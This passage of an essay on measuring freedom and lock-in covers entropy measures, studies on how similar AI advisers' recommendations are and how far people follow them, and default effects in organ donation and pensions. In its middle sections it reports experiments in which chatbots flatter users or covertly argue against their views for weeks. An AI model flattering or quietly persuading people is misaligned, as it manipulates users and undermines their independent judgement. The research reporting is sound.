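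The same limit applies when economists use the measure on real data. In *Measuring Consumer Freedom*, Chen, Rommeswinkel and colleagues (2021) built an index of consumer freedom from a measure related to Suppes's entropy and applied it to American spending from 2004 to 2017. The index was flat until 2009 and then rose substantially. The rise shows that spending became more evenly spread over goods, but explaining it would take other evidence.

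### Who controls the outcome?

If every council threw an eight-sided die instead of debating, the expected shares would be equal and the entropy would be close to 3 bits, higher than before the advisers arrived, but few people would call that an improvement in self-government. In the slides for *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2020) similarly points out that a 50:50 lottery that gives someone an apple or a banana may not be as good as a 50:50 chance that she will choose one or the other.

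Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, therefore measures how far people's outcomes depend on what they do. The measure is the mutual information between their strategies, S, and their outcomes, O:

I(S; O) = H(O) − H(O | S)

The first term is Suppes's entropy, applied to outcomes. The second is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the person did. Suppose a council is equally likely to vote for either of two options, and officials deliver the one it voted for nine times out of ten. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 remains after the vote, so the mutual information, which measures the council's control, is 0.53 bits. If officials ignored the vote and held a lottery, the whole bit would remain and the mutual information would be zero. Under perfect control, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the entropy.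 The cities always get what they vote for, so their figures are again 2.71 and 0.56.

The formula combines two kinds of predictability that are easy to confuse. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) ranks social situations by how few different outcomes can follow from a person's own choice. This kind of predictability makes the second term small, and it is good for the person, since a long menu is of little use if she can't tell what she will get when she picks from it. The first term is small when her choice can be predicted before she makes it, as has happened in the cities.

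Mutual information can also separate the cities' contribution to a result from their advisers'. Imagine that fifty cities use an adviser that always recommends keeping children at home until seven, fifty use another that always recommends mixed-age groups, and every city does as its adviser says. The outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, which suggests healthy variety, but all of it comes from the advisers, because every city follows the same strategy of doing what its adviser recommends. If the cities had picked their advisers knowing what each would recommend, the variety would come from the cities instead. Someone has to decide which description is right before applying the formula.

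Random decisions raise a similar difficulty. In Rommeswinkel's framework, a council that decides by throwing dice gets no credit for the resulting variety, because the dice produce it. But its voting record looks the same as that of a council that made up its own mind. Rommeswinkel acknowledges that where people may be randomising, records of actions aren't enough to tell the two apart, and that doing so would take experiments.

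### The Montgomery buses

Rommeswinkel's main example is a simplified version of events on the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A passenger can walk to work or wait for the bus. The driver may stop or drive past. If he drives past, she can walk and arrive late, or give up the trip. If he stops, he later tells her to give up her seat to a white passenger. She can yield and stand, or refuse. If she refuses, the driver can let her stay in her seat, which Rommeswinkel takes to be her legal right, or he can call the police, who arrest her, and she loses her job.

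How often people take each action is better evidence of how much freedom an institution gives them than a list of the actions open to them. A black passenger told to give up her seat on a segregated bus could yield or refuse, but almost all of them yielded. Rommeswinkel names six women who refused, among them Claudette Colvin and Rosa Parks. If one passenger in a thousand refused (an invented figure), the choice would have an entropy of about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit if half refused. In Rommeswinkel's view, a list of the legal actions misses what the drivers really did, while a list of all possible actions would include passengers building their own vehicles.

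Discrimination also weakens the link between what a passenger did and what happened to her. A white passenger who refused to give up her seat kept it, while a black passenger who refused went to jail. Across all passengers, the result of refusing therefore depended on race, which they had not chosen. This raises the second term of the formula and lowers the mutual information.

Côté's measure can capture the same injustice, but only if one describes the options carefully. Refusing to stand was quite accessible, since a passenger who meant to refuse could do it, but refusing and then riding to work in peace was not.

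This suggests looking closely at the seven cities that still choose differently. Perhaps their teachers can't get jobs elsewhere, or universities turn their pupils away. Other councils may have noticed, and near-unanimity would then be partly a sign of fear, as it was in Montgomery. If the seven get their schools at an ordinary price and their children do well, fear is a much weaker explanation. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because Rommeswinkel's freedom measure ignores how good the outcomes are. With the same frequencies, a choice between standing and prison gets the same score as a choice between two comfortable seats. Prison counts against an institution only in a separate term for the value of the outcomes.

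Parks's refusal led to the Montgomery bus boycott and eventually to a change in the segregation rules. Entropy and mutual information both weight an option by how often people take it, so they give her choice almost no weight. Removing an option that nobody currently takes would not change either measure. This is a serious drawback for option preservation, which aims to keep options available for people who may want them later.

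### Drawing the categories

All four measures depend on what counts as one option. If an official groups the seven minority ways together as "other", the cities' entropy after convergence drops from 0.56 to 0.37 bits. If the official instead divides the dominant way into ten equally common local variants, which differ in the length of the school day, the entropy rises to about 3.65 bits, or 12.6 effective options. The cities then appear far more open than before the advisers arrived, when they had 2.71 effective options, so an official could hide the convergence by classifying the options finely enough.

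At a conference, the economist Ken Binmore asked Suppes about a version of this problem, an election between two politically identical candidates. Suppes proposed listing the properties that matter, grouping the candidates by them, and calculating the entropy over the types. Three yes-or-no properties, for example, give 2³, or eight, possible types. Two identical candidates are of the same type, so their election has zero entropy however evenly they split the vote. The ten local variants would likewise count as one type, provided that the length of the school day isn't on the list.

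Someone still has to choose the list of properties, and Rommeswinkel accepts that this choice is a value judgement. One policymaker may treat walking to work and walking after the bus has driven past as the same outcome, while another thinks the delay matters. Measuring similarity directly is also hard. One natural rule is that a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from the most similar option already on the menu. Côté reports a result by the philosopher Martin van Hees that no consistent ranking of menus can follow this rule exactly once there are four or more possible options. The best an auditor can do is probably to fix the list of properties before looking at the votes and to publish the results for more than one list.

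### From a hundred votes to one future

The entropy of votes measures how widely they are spread, which can be very different from how uncertain the future is. If a hundred voters each vote for themselves, the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, the highest possible. But if they do this at every election, anyone can predict the results. Suppes therefore also used an entropy rate, which is roughly the uncertainty about the next choice given the earlier ones, and which is zero for these voters.

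Suppes calculated the rate for an experiment in which 264 people repeatedly chose a can of soft drink from eight brands. The brands' long-run shares have an entropy of about 2.6 bits, close to that of the cities before the advisers. But many people were loyal, and someone who had just taken a Coke had a 61% chance of taking another next time. Knowing a person's previous choice reduced the uncertainty about the next one to 1.85 bits.

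If each city had always kept to its own way, the shares could have stayed at 30, 20, 15 and so on for centuries. Their entropy would have been 2.71 bits and their entropy rate zero. Such a world has variety but no real prospect of change, so whether it counts as open depends on whether one wants variety or the prospect of change.

Many of the decisions that worry writers on the long-term future, such as a world constitution, are collective. A collective decision may be certain even when people disagree widely. If all hundred cities had to adopt whichever way had the most votes, the way with 30% would win every time as long as the shares stayed the same. The electoral college shows a milder version of this effect. By Suppes's figures, the 1984 presidential election had an entropy of 1.04 bits in the popular vote but only 0.16 in the electoral college. Conversely, if all the cities are about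 to consult the same new adviser, and nobody knows which of two ways it will favour, their votes may show no spread although the result is still 1 bit uncertain today.

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in in terms of this second kind of uncertainty. To measure it, the pᵢ in the formula have to be a forecaster's probabilities for what will happen, so the result depends on the forecaster as well as on the world. Someone who knew nothing about schools might give each of the eight ways a one-in-eight chance, which comes to 3 bits even if the outcome is already settled. An overconfident forecaster would make the opposite mistake and report that an open future is closed. The hyper-informed observer in the paper's definition would avoid both mistakes, but nobody can consult that observer.

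Real forecasters can at least test themselves on the next vote. After a few decades, they would have several hundred results to compare with their predictions, and their probabilities would deserve some trust. They can't build such a record for choices three centuries away. The people making those choices may have ways of raising children that nobody has thought of yet. Even the list of options would then be wrong, and a figure in bits would mostly reflect the forecaster's assumptions.

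## Do AI advisors give similar advice, and do people follow it?

Advice alone can bring 93 of the hundred cities to the same way of schooling only if the advisers recommend much the same thing to everyone and nearly every council acts on it. Suppose all the advisers recommend the way that was already the most popular, with 30 cities, and that councils which ignore them choose as cities did before. Then 90 councils have to follow the advice to reach 93, since about three of the other ten would choose that way anyway. If only half the councils followed it, the dominant way would have 65 cities and the effective number of options would be about 3.6, well below the original 6.5 but far above the 1.5 in the example.

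Researchers have mostly used separate experiments to study whether AI systems are similar and whether people follow their advice. The evidence that the systems resemble one another is much stronger than the evidence that people do what they recommend.

### Why the models resemble one another

The advisers are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests three reasons why models from rival companies might give similar answers. They all learn from large parts of the same public internet. Companies train them further on people's ratings of their answers, and raters at different companies may agree on what makes an answer helpful. The models share a basic design, the transformer. Some models may also have learned from text that other models wrote.

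Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these contributes, because the companies keep most details of their training secret. Spiro also puts the number of major models at three to five, so even if each were different, the hundred cities would share only a few advisers.

Some of the similarity in AI advice may come from people. Spiro compared the topics on which models and human forecasters made their typical mistakes. The patterns were already similar before ChatGPT came out, with a correlation of 0.87, but this is weak evidence because it is based on only five topics. If the correlation holds, the models inherited some common human errors, and cities without AI would have shared them too.

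### Letting a model choose

A language model is trained to predict which words are likely to come next, so it tends to give the likely answer. Asked for a romantic drama everybody should see, it is more likely to name *Titanic* than a little-known film. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested how this tendency affects the choices people let a model make for them.

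Their first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed, such as those for singers, newspapers and hobbies. The researchers made 50 pairs from the pages each person had followed and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the person. A personalised agent received the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that the model had written from their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

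Both agents favoured popular pages. The generic agent's choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline, and the personalised agent's were 0.08 less distinctive. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) But the agents could pick only pages the person already liked, which left little room for a large effect.

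In the second study, which allowed more varied choices, Matz and colleagues had 348 people choose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, then do the same for books and podcasts. Agents chose from the same catalogues. This time the generic agent's choices were less distinctive than people's own by 2.2 standard deviations, a very large gap, though perhaps unsurprising for an agent not tailored to individual users. The personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own by 0.74 standard deviations.

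Personalisation therefore did a lot to preserve the differences between people. But in both studies, the personalised agent also narrowed the range of each person's choices on at least one measure of variety, because an agent that knows what someone usually likes tends to give her more of it. In the Facebook study, for example, it spread its choices over topics 0.31 standard deviations less evenly than the baseline did, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

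If each of the hundred cities had an adviser that knew its history well, the cities might stay as varied as before, but each would become less likely to try something new. The entropy of their votes would stay about the same, while the entropy rate would fall.

These agents made the choice themselves rather than giving advice. Matz and colleagues also had ChatGPT reorder the catalogues for some of the human participants, putting the items it recommended at the top. People could still see all 150 items, and the new order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. So the flattening may depend on people handing over the decision. How willing they are to do that depends on the task. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers for a series of everyday tasks. People declined to consult any of them in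 12% of cases, and declined to let any of them act on their behalf in 38%.

### Time is a river

The agents in those experiments all ran on OpenAI's models, so the experiments could not test whether switching to a rival would help. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models from many companies. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, selected 100, and had every model answer each one 50 times. Their main results cover 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were for each pair of answers they compared. Identical answers score 1.

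For most pairs of models, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Repeated answers from a single model were even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers are weaker evidence of sameness than they seem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two descriptions of phone cases are more alike than a description of a phone case and a poem. A fairer comparison is with answers to the same request that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found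 that 20% to 32% of such pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, though much less than the raw figures suggest.

Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with, but an experiment by Wenger and Kenett provides some evidence. They found that on creative tasks, different models' answers resemble one another much more than different people's do (cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

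The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, its share was 85%, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and they could increase the variety just by changing the request. But a council that asks once, with an ordinary request, will usually get the river metaphor.

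*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four models' answers with those on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. On the posts where the forum agreed most, the top comments overwhelmingly told the person to leave. The models noticed much the same problems as the commenters, but they sympathised and hedged, and all four departed furthest from the forum on these posts. So models can agree with one another without repeating the most common human opinion. It is hard to know whether the models or the forum gave better advice, since both heard only one side of the story.

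### Wrong in the same way

Models may give the same answer because it is right, so researchers look at how often they agree on questions they get wrong. Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

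Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition may therefore not produce a variety of advisers, because if everyone switches to the most accurate models, they may also be switching to the ones that are most alike.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because question writers try to include a tempting wrong answer, and people fall for it too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was an attractive one. Many human law students might have chosen it too. Whatever the cause, shared errors make a majority vote less accurate. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the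 questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Spiro found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes are now known, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

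That may be too strong, because even forecasters with nothing in common would have somewhat correlated errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If three people independently gave every event a probability of about 50%, they would all be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it did not, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. Spiro says human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

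Copies of a single model are the extreme case. When n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

effective number of forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies of the same model was about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A simulated prediction market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2%.

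Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee much independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. If a city gets the same recommendation from three companies' AI advisers, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it may seem.

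### One chance or a hundred

Correlation also changes how often anyone tries something unusual. Suppose each of the hundred cities has a 1% chance of trying apprenticeships in a given decade. If the cities decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If they all follow one adviser instead, and it has a 1% chance of recommending apprenticeships that decade, the chance is 1%. With five independent advisers serving twenty cities each, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

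In all three cases, an average of one city per decade tries apprenticeships. With independent cities, one or two try them in most decades, and the others can watch how the children turn out. With a common adviser, no city tries them for a thousand years on average, and then all hundred switch at once, which leaves no city to compare them with. Over a single century, the chance of at least one trial is almost 100% for independent cities and just under 10% for cities with a common adviser.

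The calculation depends on what makes the advice vary. A language model's answers are usually partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. If the common adviser had an independent 1% chance of recommending apprenticeships to each council, the chance of at least one trial would again be 63%. The 1% figure applies when the recommendation is the same in every conversation and changes only when the company changes the model. Real advisers are somewhere between these extremes. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that they are nearer the repetitive end, but the rare metaphors for time show that some variation remains.

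Kim and colleagues simulated how this loss of variety can hurt job applicants. Each simulated firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of them were no doubt a poor fit, and human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has far fewer real chances than there are firms.

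### From advice to action

This similarity matters to the cities only if the councils follow their advisers' recommendations. The most quoted figure on whether people follow AI advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In their trial of 2,302 people in Britain, many participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of those later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was 60% even for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations.

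If councils behaved like this, the hundred cities would converge a lot, though not as far as in the example. With 75% uptake, about 82 or 83 cities would choose the dominant way, and there would be about 2.2 effective options. But 75% is probably too high for this purpose, because people reported on their own behaviour and a chatbot often recommends what its user already has in mind. Someone who already planned to see a doctor when her chatbot advised it can truthfully report that she followed the advice.

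Experiments with real stakes and a control group avoid this problem, and their results vary. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another participant, and some with nobody. After exclusions, about 420 of the 572 participants made the decision and the rest served as human advisers. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice. These differences could be due to chance, though an effect of a few pounds is still possible.

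The advice itself may explain why so little happened. When asked directly to make the decision, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. It was far more accommodating in conversation, where it did not always suggest an amount. When it did, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. This is a reason for caution about the evidence on similarity, nearly all of which comes from models answering set questions on their own. A model may give the same answer every time in such tests and still give different advice to people who want different things.

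In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether this kind of accommodation pushes people further apart. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Before each decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them by offering 63% more arguments for the side they leaned towards than for the other.

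After people talked with a chatbot, the gap between those who leaned one way and those who leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the conversations would drive the two sides apart. The gap clearly shrank on ten individual tasks and clearly grew on only one. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the conversations outweighed the flattery, and people's answers did become more accurate on tasks with a right answer. With a chatbot instructed to flatter more, the gap shrank less but did not grow.

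This is the most direct experimental evidence that AI advice makes choices converge. The effect is moderate and leaves most differences between people in place. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a right answer and matters of preference. This makes it harder to explain the donation result by supposing that advice works on questions of fact but fails on questions of generosity.

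*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a hospital in China that covered more than 10,000 visits. The researchers gave a random half of certain doctors' patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers think this is because recommending a medicine that harms someone is legally riskier for an AI company than recommending an unnecessary test.

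Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of them used it. Among those who did, Chen and colleagues estimate that it reduced prescriptions by 27 points and increased testing by 16. One slanted chatbot thus shifted many real decisions in the same direction, even though its advice had to go through a doctor. The effect came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, so it depended on patients repeating the advice and doctors listening.

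### Moving together without becoming alike

People can all move in the same direction without ending up closer together. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. A control group read a fixed text of AI-written considerations instead.

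Right after the conversation, people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones, than the control group did. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction. But Rahman and colleagues did not detect people's values, or the advice they wrote, becoming more alike. Most of the shift had gone by the next task, which people did without AI.

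When people have to choose between two options, a push that shifts everyone's values equally can make their votes converge, even if their values stay as varied as before. Suppose the 100 cities vary along a bell curve in how much they value achievement, and the half above the average choose an ambitious kind of school. If every city moves up by 0.4 standard deviations, about 66 will be above the old dividing line. After five such pushes, if none wore off, 98 would be. But the experiment provides no evidence that such pushes add up, since the one it measured faded within a single session.

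### Open and hidden persuasion

An adviser could also try to change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 conversations. Debaters who had chosen their own issues and prepared for hours moved people's opinions on policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

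The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Since a chatbot can't make anyone sit through such a conversation, the researchers conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy.

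*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar argument. Every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to AI that out-argues the best human persuaders, but Tadepalli finds no evidence that it has changed much outside experiments.

This is less reassuring for the hundred cities than for elections. A voter can close the chat window when a chatbot starts arguing with her, but the councils ask for advice and want to hear the arguments. Their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden campaign, except that an honest adviser isn't trying to win. The hidden chatbot also argued against whatever each user believed, so it pushed people with opposite views in opposite directions. The experiment did not test what happens when one system steadily nudges everyone the same way. That would be hard to notice from outside, because there would be no campaign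 and no losing side to complain.

### Handing over the judgement

Records of ordinary conversations show how often people go beyond asking a chatbot for advice and let it judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would leave moral judgements to the AI, and that the user would let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values.

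Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and felt that the messages had not really been theirs. Users also rated the risky conversations higher than average, so a company that trains its models on user ratings may end up encouraging them.

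None of this measures convergence directly, because Sharma and colleagues did not compare what different users went on to choose. Low rates of severe risk wouldn't rule out convergence, because the researchers explicitly do not count deference as a harm in itself. A councillor who asks for an honest opinion, thinks it over and agrees would hardly register in their figures, and most of the councillors in the hundred cities could be like that.

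Some people want an adviser who disagrees with them. Park and colleagues found that when people chose whom to ask about a dilemma, the most popular adviser, with 40% of the choices, argued from the user's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. People with different values might therefore pick advisers that reason differently. But when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers that also reached the decision their values seemed to favour.

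### Weeks and years

Soft lock-in would take decades, and the experiments are short. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to people more than personalisation did. This suggests that habit alone could make people more receptive to an adviser, though feeling close to a chatbot is not the same as changing a decision because of it.

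*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. These conversations shifted their preferences about whether to take personal matters to an AI or to another person, even when they had not chosen to use AI for support. If such changes last, people may gradually lose other advisers who could have given them different advice.

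Over some months of follow-up in the hospital experiment, the drop in prescriptions faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot remained 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests. At that level of chatbot use, doctors who had seen these patients did not treat their other patients differently, and they showed no lasting change after the experiment ended.

Spiro tested whether AI had gradually influenced forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters' estimates moved towards what AI models would later predict. But the estimates were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence of AI. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models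 in the study, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

No study has measured whether AI advice makes people's careers, marriages or collective decisions more alike over years. A good test would be to give some towns a single adviser and others several different ones, then compare the towns' choices over a decade or more. But companies replace their models every few months, so the advice would keep changing during the study.

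## How firmly do defaults settle choices that remain free?

The hundred cities could also end up alike without taking anyone's advice. Suppose a rule puts schoolchildren in mixed-age groups unless the city council votes for something else, and most councils don't vote because they have more urgent business. Whoever wrote the rule has then chosen for most of the cities, even though each was free to choose another way of schooling.

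Defaults are the best-studied way of steering people without removing any of their options. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein urged governments and employers to use them. A nudge, in their sense, predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or much altering its price, and people must be able to avoid it easily and cheaply. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that a nudge preserves freedom, because anyone who dislikes the result can opt out. Besides, something has to happen to a person who makes no choice, so somebody usually has to pick a default anyway. (They didn't always want one. According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, they thought people should have to say whether they would join the organ donor register.)

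Critics reply that an opt-out protects few people if few people use it. Suppose 99% of people keep a default. Nearly all of them may be content, or half might have chosen something else if they had thought about it. The opt-out rate is the same in both cases, and so is accessibility in Côté's sense, because anyone who tried to opt out would succeed. Researchers have to find out what similar people choose under a different default, or under none, to tell the two cases apart.

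### Why people keep a default

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why defaults influence people. Accepting a default takes little effort, whereas changing it may require a form, a phone call or an hour of thinking about something unpleasant. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, the default gives people a reference point, so they judge the alternatives by what they would gain or lose compared with it, and losses usually feel larger than gains of the same size.

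The effort of switching away from a default is an obstacle, though often a small one. A default can also imply a recommendation, which is a kind of advice, and following it can be sensible for someone who knows little about the matter. A default can also act as a reference point, so that a person might prefer whichever option she starts with. She may then have no settled preference for the default to override.

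In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested how defaults affect a free choice by asking 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When newcomers had to opt in to be organ donors, 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. Changing status took one mouse click, so physical effort can't explain much of the gap. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. It seems, then, that the non-donor default led people away from what they would otherwise have chosen, while the donor default made little difference.

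### Donors on paper

*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) summarises Johnson and Goldstein's comparison of 11 European countries, which became much more famous than their experiment. In the seven countries that presume consent, an average of 98% of people counted as willing donors because they had not opted out. In the four where people have to opt in, about 15% had done so.

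This sixfold difference is in recorded consent, and it has not carried over to actual donations. Dallacker and colleagues followed the number of deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which all switched to an opt-out system. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch had no detectable effect beyond that trend. Güntürkün and colleagues compared six places that switched with 18 that kept an opt-in system, and estimated that switching increased deceased donors by 7%, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 18%.

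An earlier review by Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), *Does changing defaults save lives?*, was more favourable, finding higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under presumed consent, though it too treated the default as one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier before-and-after studies did not allow for the upward trend, and so could credit the default with growth that would have happened anyway. The evidence against a benefit covers only five or six cases, so a modest one is still possible.

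Registration is only one step towards a donation, since hospitals also need surgeons and coordinators, and relatives can often still refuse. Relatives may care whether the dead person made a choice. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where people have to register actively. Among medically suitable patients, hospitals recovered organs 32 to 44 percentage points more often from those who had registered. This may be partly because people who register tend to have families who approve of donation. But relatives can also infer more about what the person wanted from a decision to register than from a failure to opt out, which reveals very little.

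The switch also seems to have affected a choice the default did not cover. Güntürkün and colleagues found that donations from living people, most of which are kidneys, fell by 29%. In their surveys and experiments, people were less willing to donate while alive under an opt-out system, partly because they thought it had already solved the organ shortage.

### Savings that leak away

Pension defaults depend less on other people, because the employer can start transferring money itself. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Far more new employees took part than before. Many also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination that very few employees had chosen for themselves.

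Some of the others would have joined later anyway. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a graph of workers hired before automatic enrolment. About 55% of them were in the plan by their second month and about 80% by their twentieth. So for many people the default only made them join sooner.

The effect on savings is smaller still. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed employees at several firms over time. Many left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who leave often withdraw much of their balance. Some plans also raise the contribution rate every year unless the employee opts out, but only 40% of employees with that default accepted the first increase. Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment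 raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run, and that automatic increases add another 0.3%.

The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* compares employees hired before and after their firms introduced both features together. The estimated gap in saving between the two groups fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers replaced the optimistic assumptions of simpler forecasts with actual behaviour. That extra saving is worth having, but the defaults don't come close to settling how much people save. When people change jobs, they have to decide again what to do with the money, and many then undo part of what the default did.

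### What the averages hide

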